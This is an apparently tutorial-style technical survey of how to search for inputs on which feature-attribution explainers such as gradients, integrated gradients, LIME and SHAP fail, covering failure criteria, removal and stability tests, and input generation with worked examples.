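# Methods for finding inputs on which feature-attribution explanations fail

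## Feature-attribution explainers and two ways to search for their failures

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the entries in a loan application. People use attribution because the models that predict best, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are usually too complicated to interpret directly.

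An explainer is the procedure that produces the scores. It is a function $g$ that takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns $d$ numbers, one per feature. Its output is $g(f, x)$, or $g(x)$ when the model stays the same. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a medical example. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explainer gives positive weights to sneezing and headache and a negative weight to the absence of fatigue. A doctor can compare these weights with what she knows about flu before she acts on the prediction.

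Four explainers cover most of the ideas in use. The input gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scores a feature by the derivative of the output with respect to it, which is how fast the output changes when only that feature moves slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which average that derivative along the straight line from a neutral baseline input (such as a black image) to $x$, then multiply the average by the feature's total change along the line. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, switches parts of the input off at random, records the model's output each time, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples close to $x$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee,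 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores a feature by how much the model's expected output changes once the feature's value is known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

These explainers can give different attributions for the same prediction even when each is calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation behind SHAP splits it equally, and they call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Changing the settings of a single explainer can also change its attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, for the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), integrated gradients return (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0).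 The baseline, the number of samples and every other setting are therefore part of $g$, and a tester has to fix them before looking for failures. Otherwise a change of setting could be mistaken for a fault in the explainer.

### Who relies on the scores

Financial firms make heavy use of feature-attribution explainers. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, received responses from 118 firms, three quarters of which already used AI. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explainability method. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which ranks the features overall, and SHAP (64%).

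Their supervisors want explanations too. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that supervisors need them to assess models that feed into capital requirements, notice when an insurer is underpricing risk, and detect unlawful discrimination against customers. They also describe international guidance for insurance supervisors under which an insurer might have to use a tool such as Shapley values or LIME alongside any complex AI system. They list inaccuracy, instability and misleading explanations among the weaknesses of existing techniques, which raises some doubt about requiring such tools.

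Model developers use attribution for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees this knows the data need cleaning. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, add scientific discovery to debugging and regulatory audit as uses of attribution.

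All of these users normally see one explanation per prediction. A loan officer cannot tell from a single list of scores that the list would have been quite different if the applicant's income had been a few pounds lower. To find that out, someone has to compute explanations for other inputs and compare them.

### The search problem in two forms

A search often begins from a seed, an original input $x$ whose explanation serves as the reference. The perturbation ball $B(x, r)$ is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance $r$ of the seed. If distance means the largest change in any one feature, the ball is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which tests explainers on image classifiers, sets $r$ to 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.03 for small photographs of objects and 0.05 for photographs of faces.

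The tester also needs a discrepancy $\mathfrak{D}$, which measures how much two explanations differ. Huang and colleagues consider three: the mean squared difference between the scores, one divided by their Pearson correlation, and one divided by their structural similarity, a measure designed for comparing images. A larger value is meant to indicate a larger difference. An explanation counts as failed if it meets a failure criterion, which typically sets a threshold on the discrepancy and requires the model's prediction to stay the same.

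Given these ingredients, a tester can ask how common failures are. Let $F$ be the set of inputs whose explanations fail, and let $q$ be a probability distribution over the ball. The failure probability is

$$P_F(x) = \int_{B(x,r)} \mathbb{1}[x' \in F]\; q(x')\, dx',$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[x' \in F]$ equals 1 if the explanation of $x'$ fails and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the share of inputs drawn from $q$ on which the explanation fails. Screening estimates this share by drawing many inputs and applying the criterion to each. The ball is optional: $q$ could just as well describe the loan applications that reach a bank in a year, given a criterion that can judge each of their explanations.

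Or the tester can ask how bad the worst failure is. For a classifier, that means solving

$$\max_{x' \in B(x,r)} \mathfrak{D}\big(g(x), g(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to } x' \text{ keeping the predicted class of } x.$$

The solution is the worst-case discrepancy, which adversarial optimisation searches for by changing an input step by step to increase the discrepancy. The problem no longer depends on the distribution $q$, so any input in the ball that keeps the prediction counts, however unlikely it is in practice.

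Most of the computation in both searches goes into explainer calls. An explainer call computes an explanation for one input, and the computation required varies widely between explainers. An input gradient takes one backward pass through the network. Integrated gradients take between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. An exact Shapley calculation has to evaluate all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, can use a sample of the subsets instead. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME, using 5,000 samples on a laptop, took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but around ten minutes for Inception, an image network from Google. At ten minutes each, 10,000 explainer calls would take 69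 days. Hardware has improved since 2016, but the number of calls a search needs still matters to a tester.

### An example with two features

Suppose an alarm system reports the higher of two sensor readings:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

The function is simple, but image networks contain many copies of it, in the "max-pooling" layers that keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. Simonyan and colleagues write out the gradient rule for such a layer: the whole derivative goes to whichever input attained the maximum, and the others get zero. The gradient explainer therefore returns (1, 0) when the first reading is higher and (0, 1) when the second is. (At an exact tie the gradient has no unique value, but under continuous sampling a tie has probability zero.)

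Take the seed (1.00, 0.95). The output is 1.00 and the explanation is (1, 0), so the first sensor gets all the credit. Now let each reading move by up to $r = 0.03$ in either direction, and write $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for the two perturbations. The second reading overtakes the first when

$$0.95 + \delta_2 > 1.00 + \delta_1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \delta_2 - \delta_1 > 0.05.$$

The difference $\delta_2 - \delta_1$ is at most 0.06, when the first reading falls by 0.03 and the second rises by 0.03. The explanation therefore flips only near that corner of the square.

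Both explanations are accurate where they apply, because the output follows the first reading at the seed and the second at the corner. Whether this kind of flip counts as a failure depends on the criterion, but we assume for now that it does.

For the failure probability, let both perturbations be uniform and independent. The allowed inputs form a square with sides of 0.06. The failing ones form a right-angled triangle in the corner, with two sides of 0.01. Dividing one area by the other gives

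$$P_F = \frac{0.01^2}{2 \times 0.06^2} = \frac{1}{72} \approx 1.4\%.$$

The worst-case search can use the mean squared difference as its discrepancy. Pearson correlation is uninformative with two features, because the correlation between two pairs of unequal numbers is always 1 or −1. Away from ties, the explainer returns only (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the largest possible mean squared difference is 1. An optimiser can stop at the corner (0.97, 0.98), which is certain to fail. The output there is 0.98, down from 1.00, but all of the credit has moved from one sensor to the other.

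So the same explainer, tested at the same seed, fails on only 1.4% of inputs yet reaches the maximum possible discrepancy. These figures are compatible because the first measures how often the explainer fails and the second measures how large the discrepancy can get, as varying the radius shows.

| Radius $r$ | Share of inputs on which the explanation flips | Worst-case discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
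| 0.02 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.026 | 0.07% | 1 |
| 0.03 | 1.4% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 12.5% | 1 |

From the second row to the last, flips become about 170 times as common, but the worst case stays the same. The maximum alone is therefore not enough to distinguish an explainer that flips on one input in eight from one that flips on fewer than one in a thousand.

The worst-case discrepancy can also change while the probability of failure stays the same. If the model is instead $0.1(x_1 + x_2) + 0.8\max(x_1, x_2)$, the lower reading always has some influence, and the gradient flips from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) on the same triangle of inputs. If every flip still counts as a failure, the probability remains 1.4%, but the worst-case discrepancy drops from 1 to 0.64.

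Unlike the maximum, the failure probability also depends on $q$. Suppose the two sensors share a power supply and their errors always coincide, so that $\delta_1 = \delta_2$. Then the second reading never overtakes the first, and the failure probability is zero. But the corner (0.97, 0.98) is still in the ball, and anyone able to set the two readings separately can reach it. A tester worried about ordinary sensor noise would want the probability, computed with a realistic $q$. The maximum is more relevant if somebody might choose the readings on purpose. Huang and colleagues compute both and treat them as complementary.

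Both numbers depend on more than the explainer. On the original model, integrated gradients with (0, 0) as the baseline gives scores of (1.00, 0) at the seed and (0, 0.98) at the corner, a change nearly as abrupt as the plain gradient's. Shapley values with the same baseline change much less. At the seed, the first reading adds 1.00 if it enters first and 0.05 if it enters second, which averages to 0.525, and the second reading gets the remaining 0.475. At the corner, the scores are 0.485 and 0.495. The two readings have switched order, but the mean squared difference is only 0.001. A tester who required a discrepancy above, say, 0.5 would record a failure for the plain gradient and integrated gradients but not for Shapley values.

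Any such result is therefore specific to one pair of model and explainer. Both kinds of search keep that pair fixed and vary only the input. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, by contrast, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) altered the model itself so that LIME and SHAP would give innocuous explanations for racially biased predictions.

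## Deciding what counts as a failed explanation

In the two-sensor example, the output barely changed, but all the attribution shifted from one sensor to the other. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the scores are meant to show. If they are meant to identify the features the model used, attribution to the wrong features is a faithfulness failure. If they are also meant to hold for very similar inputs, a large change in scores between near-identical inputs is a stability failure, even if the scores are accurate for both.

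A tester can detect faithfulness failures by comparing the attribution scores with a known answer, or by removing the top-scored features and measuring how much the model's output changes. She can detect stability failures by comparing the explanations of neighbouring inputs. She has to choose a criterion before searching, because the search returns any input that meets it, including inputs where the explanation is fine and the criterion is wrong.

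### Comparing the scores with a known answer

People want explainers because nobody knows in advance which features a trained network uses, and human annotations are a poor substitute for that knowledge. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp in the corner of its X-rays. A larger share of its patients have cancer than at a general hospital, so a model trained on images from both can perform well by relying on the timestamp. An explainer that highlighted the timestamp would then be correct, even though no doctor would mark it as a sign of cancer.

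The designer of a synthetic dataset decides which features determine the label, but a network trained on it may use different information to predict that label, because training rewards only correct labels. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. It reached 100% training accuracy using the edge objects alone. Scoring explanations against the design would have penalised an explainer for correctly giving the centre no importance. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many models can be equally accurate while using different information.

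The same doubt applies to comparisons between networks. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of image network to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. Three explainers put over 90% of their attribution inside the shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a vision transformer, which can combine information from any part of the image. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer was using the background. If so, the explainers were right, and the lower figure is a result of how the model works.

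Zhou and colleagues get around this by making every other feature useless. They take a dataset with two classes, keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that sees only the original features can then expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% when $r = 0.5$. Next they add an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, to the images that now belong to one class. A model that clearly beats the ceiling must be using the altered region $F$. (Luck is not a serious alternative: with 200 test images and random labels, the chance of 95% accuracy is below $10^{-40}$.) The explainer's scores $s_i$ should therefore fall almost entirely inside $F$:

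$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|} \approx 1.$$

The region has to cover every place where an artefact could have appeared, because a model can also base its prediction on the absence of one.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of easily confused bird species, and 70% of the networks passed 95% accuracy. None of the five explainers tested consistently placed nearly all of its attribution in the manipulated region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from random scores. The explainers were often better at finding a watermark that was present than at showing that its absence had decided the prediction. Attention weights, which some researchers read as scores for the words in a text, did worse. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every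 article to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. The model exceeded 97% accuracy, so it had to be using the articles, yet they received only 8.6% of the attention while making up 7.9% of the words.

This guarantee is statistical. A model with 96% accuracy on random labels must be relying on the artefact in general, but it could still respond to something else in a particular image. The method is therefore better suited to comparing explainers over a whole dataset than to proving that one explanation failed. It also requires a new model, so it cannot test the one already in use. Zhou and colleagues recommend it as a "dry run" before a developer analyses the real model.

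#### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues remove the uncertainty about training by not training at all. Their main network finds the most common foreground colour in an image by counting pixels, and they set all its weights themselves. The basic component tests whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big),$$

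where $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$ is a standard operation in neural networks. The result is 1 if $x$ exceeds $i$ and 0 otherwise. Two of these components together recognise an exact number, and three exact numbers (for red, green and blue) recognise a colour. One of their networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, roughly half as many as a small conventional image network. Every pixel in a foreground patch affects the output equally, so the correct answer is known pixel by pixel.

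Zhang and colleagues scored each explainer with $F_1$, which combines precision (how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the relevant area it covers), and counted anything below 0.5 as a failure. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background, a dark grey of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. LIME, which scores groups of pixels when applied to images, passed or failed depending on the algorithm that formed the groups. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but could not reliably tell which of them counted for the prediction and which against it, so it passed only when the signs of the scores were ignored.

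A failure on one such network refutes the claim that an explainer is faithful on all networks of that type, but a pass proves much less, since the explainer might fail on another.

Lee and colleagues build smaller networks that each isolate one behaviour, as a unit test isolates one function of a program. All the explainers they tested did well on a simple weighted sum but worse when one feature cancelled the effect of another. The cancellation pushes hidden units to a point where their gradient is zero, so gradient-based explainers give both features a score of zero even though both matter. Integrated gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling.

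One of their tests exposed a software fault using features that add the same amount to the score of every class and so cannot affect the prediction. DeepLIFT, an explainer that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, should have assigned these features no importance. The version in Captum, a popular library, had an average error of 62.9. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues applied the calculation to the raw class scores and normalised the results, as DeepLIFT's designers had recommended. A tester who found this failure by searching might easily have blamed the method rather than the code.

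#### When the mechanism is known but the scores are not

Knowing exactly how a model works does not always settle what the scores should be. The two-sensor model has no hidden parts, yet the gradient and the Shapley values disagree about it, and each is correct by its own definition. Lee and colleagues obtain their reference scores by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero, which favors explainers that make the same comparison. They supply no reference scores for some of their networks, including one that tests "shattered gradients", where a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the gradient. This happens at $x = 100$ in the function $\text{ReLU}(x - 100)$, and the two-sensor model has the same kind of kink.

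An explanation most clearly fails when it highlights features that the model ignores completely. LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, as Zhou and colleagues point out, but an explanation from either method would be wrong if it did this.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, in *Do Explanations Explain?*, create such features for networks that have already been trained. They freeze the network, start from an image of random noise $X$, and optimise a patch $a$ until it produces a chosen output $\Phi_a$. They then optimise a second patch $n$ to produce a different output while leaving $\Phi_a$ alone. To do this, they add two penalties to the objective for the second patch:

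$$\big(\Phi_a(X_{a,n}) - \Phi_a(X_a)\big)^2 + \big(\Phi_a(X_n) - \Phi_a(X)\big)^2.$$

Here the subscripts show which patches are in the image. The penalties are small only if adding $n$ makes no difference to $\Phi_a$, whether or not $a$ is in the image. The explanation of $\Phi_a$ should then give $n$ a score of zero.

Over 1,000 generated images, the ratio of attribution on the null patch to total attribution was 0.047 for Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, and 0.135 for GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from a network's late layers. The ratio was 0.534 for integrated gradients, 0.835 for the plain gradient and 1.03 for DeepSHAP. (It can exceed 1 when scores are signed.) The ranking changed when either of two patches was sufficient for the output. A fair explanation should attribute the output to both, but Extremal Perturbation tended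 to highlight only one, as might be expected from a method that looks for the smallest region.

These tests have weaknesses too. Removing the null patches, which was supposed to make no difference, still changed the output by about 7% on average. A patch can also have no overall effect because the effects of its individual pixels cancel out. The gradient measures the effect of changing single pixels slightly, so its high score on the null patch may be accurate by that measure. The figure shows only that a gradient is a bad guide to the effect of removing a patch.

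Most of the work goes into building the test, which involves training special models, designing networks or running an optimisation for each image. Applying the test then takes little work, because each input needs one explainer call and a comparison with the stored answer.

### Removing the top-scored features

Removal tests need no prior answer and work on any trained model. If the top-scored features really mattered, deleting them should reduce the model's confidence in its prediction. A standard version, called comprehensiveness, is

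$$\text{Comp} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x_{\text{removed}})_{\hat{y}},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the class predicted for $x$, and $x_{\text{removed}}$ is the input with its top-scored features replaced by something uninformative. A high value is good. Sufficiency uses the same subtraction but keeps only the top-scored features, so a low value is good. A tester might repeat the comparison with 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the features removed. That takes one explainer call and five evaluations of the model, which adds almost nothing to the cost of a slow explainer.

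These tests can mislead when one feature can substitute for another. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an OR function with two active inputs, where removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so the first one removed appears useless. The two-sensor model behaves in almost the same way. Setting the first reading to zero lowers the output only from 1.00 to 0.95, because the second sensor compensates. A tester judging by the size of the drop would conclude that the gradient had attributed the output entirely to a nearly worthless feature.

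The altered inputs are a more general problem. A sentence with half its words blanked out, or a photograph with grey holes in it, differs greatly from the model's training data. Critics usually object that the tester cannot know whether confidence fell because an important feature was missing or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection too weak. They argue that for one particular trained model the cause is clear, because the features were replaced and the output changed. They object instead that such a test measures something people do not expect it to measure.

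Hase and colleagues illustrate this with BERT, a language model, trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. The tester removes a word by replacing it with a placeholder token, so every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the placeholder. Because the placeholder never appeared in the training data for this task, the model's output for it depends largely on the initial weights and training settings. A different random seed could therefore change a word's importance even if the data stayed the same. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned, and Hase and colleagues call explanations that don't "socially misaligned". They apply the same argument to removal tests.

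Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs so that it can learn what to do when words are missing. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Across six text datasets, this Counterfactual Training lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. It raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points compared with standard training.

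Counterfactual Training also changed the test results considerably. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME had a sufficiency score of 20.0 with standard models, worse than the 11.9 of a search-based explainer called Anchors (lower is better). After Counterfactual Training the order reversed, with LIME at 27.1 and Anchors at 31.0. Most methods scored worse on both metrics with the new models. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find a subset of words that pushes a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the model has never seen such inputs. This had improved the scores of some explanations that appeared good.

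The remedy produces a different model, which is a drawback for anyone testing one that is already in use. Hase and colleagues want developers to train the deployed model this way from the start. For existing text models, they recommend hiding words from the attention mechanism or using the placeholder token, which disturbed the models less than the alternatives. With BERT on a dataset of film reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the placeholder did. They do not claim that their training completely removes the influence of random seeds.

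*AttributionLab* allows a direct check of removal tests, because the correct ranking of the explainers is known for its networks. To imitate a trained network on strange inputs, Zhang and colleagues gave one version of the network extra channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the count unpredictably. They then ranked the explainers by removal tests and compared the result with the correct ranking.

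| Test | Rank correlation with the correct ranking, ordinary network | With unpredictable responses to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (remove top-scored pixels first) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Insertion (add top-scored pixels first) | 0.42 | 0.02 |

With unpredictable responses, the insertion test was no better than a random ranking. The size of the drop depends on how Zhang and colleagues designed the disturbance, so it may not carry over to real networks. But even without any disturbance, the correlation was only 0.42, so strange inputs cannot be the only problem with these tests.

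Khakzar and colleagues test explainers on unfamiliar inputs, such as patches surrounded by noise, and defend this on the grounds that an attribution method should identify contributions for any input to the function. That seems right if the question is what the network computes. Such tests are less helpful to a loan officer who wants to know what the model learned from past applicants and will never see an application with half the fields blank.

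### Comparing explanations of neighbouring inputs

A stability test requires only one explainer call for the seed $x$ and one for each variant $x'$ that the tester compares with it. The tester doesn't need a correct answer or altered training.

There are two ways to fail. Write $c(x)$ for the predicted class and $\rho(x, x')$ for the Pearson correlation between the two explanations. With cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6, the failure regions are

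$$F_1 = \{x' : c(x') = c(x) \text{ and } \rho(x, x') < 0.4\},$$

$$F_2 = \{x' : c(x') \neq c(x) \text{ and } \rho(x, x') > 0.6\}.$$

In $F_1$ the prediction stays the same but the explanation changes. For example, the explanation might attribute a customer's loan refusal to her debts and then, after a trivial correction to her form, to her age. In $F_2$ the prediction changes but the explanation stays the same. If an attacker alters an image just enough to change its predicted class, someone who inspects the explanation will see the usual heatmap and have no reason to suspect anything.

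If the discrepancy is one divided by the correlation, the cut-offs become 2.5 and about 1.67. This conversion only works for positive correlations. Two nearly opposite explanations with a correlation of −0.8 have a discrepancy of −1.25, which is below 1.67, so the explanation would count as preserved. Applying the cut-offs to the correlation itself is safer.

#### Why 0.4 and 0.6 are conventions

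The 0.4 cutoff for calling two explanations different does not follow from the definition of correlation, and it can classify the same proportional change differently. Suppose an explanation of a 100-pixel image scores ten pixels 1 and the rest 0. If the explanation of a neighbouring input also highlights ten pixels, five of them the same, the correlation is 0.44, so this is not a failure. If each explanation instead highlights thirty pixels and they share fifteen, the correlation is 0.29, which counts as a failure even though half of the highlighted pixels were replaced in both cases.

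The correlation also depends on the position of the highlighted pixels. Suppose ten highlighted pixels form a vertical line in a 10 × 10 image, and the line moves one column to the right. The two heatmaps then share no highlighted pixels, and their correlation is −0.11. A person might not notice the difference, but the explanation has failed badly by this criterion. Blurring both heatmaps before comparing them would raise the correlation, so a tester could turn a failure into a pass by preparing the scores differently.

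The failure probability can also depend on the cut-off. In the version of the sensor model where the lower reading always keeps some influence, the flip has a mean squared difference of 0.64, so the explanation fails on 1.4% of inputs with a cut-off of 0.6 and on none with a cut-off of 0.7. Justifying a cut-off would require finding out how much two explanations must differ before people draw different conclusions from them, and this might differ between radiologists and loan officers. Until then, it makes sense to report results at several cut-offs.

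#### False alarms

The second region can flag correct explanations. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$ exceeds a threshold. The gradient of this score is $(w_1, \dots, w_d)$ for everyone. If a small change pushes an applicant over the threshold, the decision changes but the explanation does not, so the correlation is 1 and the applicant falls in $F_2$. The explanation is still correct, because the same weights determined both decisions.

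If the explainer were instead set to explain whichever decision the model made, the weights would count towards approval on one side of the threshold and towards refusal on the other. Their signs would then reverse, and the correlation would be −1. Taking absolute values, as many heatmaps do, would bring it back to 1. The reporting checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose covers both which output the scores explain and whether they keep their signs.

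The first region also has false alarms when the explainer relies on random sampling. LIME can give different scores for the same input if it draws different samples. A tester can measure this variation by explaining the seed several times and comparing the results, which takes a few extra explainer calls. If repeated explanations of the seed have a correlation of only 0.5, she can infer little about the neighbour from a low correlation between its explanation and the seed's.

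### Whether the explainer, the model or the criterion is at fault

In the two-sensor example the gradient is right both times, so the flip is a stability failure without being a faithfulness failure.

One can argue that the gradient's abrupt change accurately reflects an instability in the model itself. Control of the output has passed from one sensor to the other, and an engineer might well want to know how close the system is to that point. An explainer that changed smoothly would hide the switch.

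The case against the explainer is that its scores can mislead people. Someone who sees (1, 0) is likely to conclude that the second sensor hardly matters, but a change of 0.03 in each reading can give it all the credit. Over that change, the output falls gradually from 1.00 to 0.98 and both readings stay near the maximum. At the same two points, the sensors' Shapley values are nearly equal and barely change. They suit a reader who wants to know how the readings compare, while the gradient suits one who wants to know what a very small adjustment would do.

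Experiments suggest that both the model and the explainer contribute. Lee and colleagues compared their hand-set network for shattered gradients with networks trained to do the same job. The trained networks' outputs closely matched those of the original, with a mean squared error of 0.003. The researchers then measured how much each explanation could change near an input, where a lower number means greater stability.

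| Explainer | Hand-set network | Trained networks (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 1.9 | 96.6 |
| LIME (linear) | 2.0 | 55.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.9 | 17.9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Input × gradient, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, became about 50 times less stable when the network changed, although the formula and the task stayed the same. This suggests that the model caused the instability. But the same change hardly affected Shapley value sampling, which suggests that the explainer was also a cause. The trained networks differed greatly (the standard deviation for input × gradient was 49.5), so the exact ratios are only rough. Even so, a tester who ran only one explainer on one network could not separate the two causes.

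Sarpong and Commey offer a third diagnosis, which attributes many reported failures to unstated choices in the explainer's specification. For example, integrated gradients can give different scores with a black baseline than with a grey one because each baseline sets a different comparison. They count the difference as a failure only if the researcher did not state the baseline or presented the scores as the single correct answer. They trace other failures to how the explainer perturbs its inputs, samples them, and modifies the gradient during backpropagation. The *AttributionLab* results fit this view well, since integrated gradients passed or failed depending on the baseline.

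It fits the sensor example less well. The gradient uses no baseline or sampling, so none of its choices are hidden, yet the explanation still flips. Sarpong and Commey give a separate account of this kind of case. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their gradients are constant within each piece and jump at the boundaries. A small movement across a boundary can change the explanation abruptly while the output hardly changes. They describe smoothing as a remedy, for example with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly perturbed copies of the input.

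Smoothing can make an explanation less accurate about the effect of small changes. In the sensor example, suppose we average the gradient over all inputs within 0.03 of each point. Around the seed, the second reading is higher in 1.4% of these inputs, so the smoothed scores are (0.986, 0.014). Around the corner, the first reading is higher in 34.7% of them, so the scores are (0.347, 0.653). The mean squared difference falls from 1 to 0.41, which no longer counts as a failure with a cut-off of 0.5. But at the corner, the explanation now gives about a third of the credit to the first sensor, even though a slight change in its reading has no effect there.

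Whether that is an error depends on the faithfulness criterion. One common measure, infidelity, draws random perturbations $I$ and compares the change in output that the scores $\phi$ predict with the change that actually occurs:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The scores that minimise it are a kind of smoothed gradient, and the best amount of smoothing depends on the perturbations the tester chooses. Very small perturbations favour the plain gradient, and larger ones favour averaging it over the neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the tension is between being faithful to the model at one point and being faithful to it on average nearby, and that stability and faithfulness are not strictly opposed.

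A tester can narrow down the cause of a single failure with a few checks. She can explain the input again to see whether random sampling is responsible, and then increase the number of samples or integration steps. She can confirm that both explanations refer to the same output and use the same baseline. (Sarpong and Commey recommend similar checks before concluding that two explainers disagree.) If the difference remains, she can change individual features slightly at both inputs and see whether the output responds as the scores predict. Only the failing inputs need these checks, which therefore add little computation to a search. If a gradient passes all of them, as it does for the two sensors, the model does behave differently at the two points. The gradient may still be the wrong explainer for a user who needs scores that hold across the whole perturbation ball.

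## Choosing and generating the inputs to screen

Once the tester has a failure criterion, she needs inputs to apply it to. In practice, the source of those inputs determines the distribution $q$ in a failure probability. The two-sensor alarm's failure probability dropped from 1.4% to zero when the readings varied together, so a failure rate means little unless she knows where the inputs came from, and she can't use it to judge inputs from other sources.

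### Held-out data

Held-out data are real examples that a developer keeps back from training, so nobody has to generate them. If they resemble the cases the model will be used on, the share with failed explanations estimates the failure rate users will see. The main check on their realism is whether they are still representative, since last year's loan applicants, for example, may differ from this year's.

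Held-out data suit a faithfulness criterion, which can be checked one explanation at a time. A stability criterion requires comparing explanations of nearby inputs, and two real photographs with thousands of pixels are seldom close enough for this. Stability tests therefore mostly use held-out data as starting points for generating nearby inputs.

Screening an existing dataset can also miss failures that occur only on inputs nobody has yet collected. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, demonstrated this by planting faults, known as trojans, in an image network. One trojan made the network classify pictures containing a small smiley emoji as bullfrogs 95.8% of the time. Planting all twelve trojans lowered accuracy on clean images by only 2.9 percentage points. A tester who screened only clean images would never see an explanation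 of a prediction caused by the emoji.

Casper and colleagues tested 16 explainers on images that contained a trigger and measured how well each heatmap matched the trigger's position. Most of the explainers struggled to outperform a simple edge detector, which does not use the network.

### Random noise around a seed

The simplest way to make variants of a seed is to add a small random number to each feature, drawn from a uniform or Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. This needs no training and hardly any computation, and the tester knows $q$ exactly. The noise resembles the small independent errors of a sensor, but it almost never produces an organised change, such as a shadow across one side of a photograph, because thousands of pixels would have to change together.

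A calculation shows how little of the perturbation ball noise explores. A colour photograph in CIFAR10, a common dataset of small images, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 features. If the noise in each is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation is close to

$$0.05\sqrt{3072/3} = 1.6,$$

with a standard deviation of only about 0.01. Along any one direction chosen in advance, the typical movement is $0.05/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.03, although the ball extends as far as 2.8 in some directions. A thousand noisy variants will all lie at nearly the same distance from the seed, and probably none will go far in the particular direction that flips the explanation.

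In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) observed this concentration of distances in noisy copies of a CIFAR10 image and found that the network misclassified many of the copies. The middle column below converts their settings to a common scale.

| Noise added to each feature | Standard deviation | Copies misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, up to ±0.05 | 0.029 | about 50% |
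| Uniform, up to ±0.06 | 0.035 | 85% |
| Gaussian | 0.040 | about 97.5% |

Raising the standard deviation by about 0.01 increases the share of copies the network misclassifies from half to nearly all. These figures come from variants of one image, which may have been close to a class boundary, so other starting images could give very different rates.

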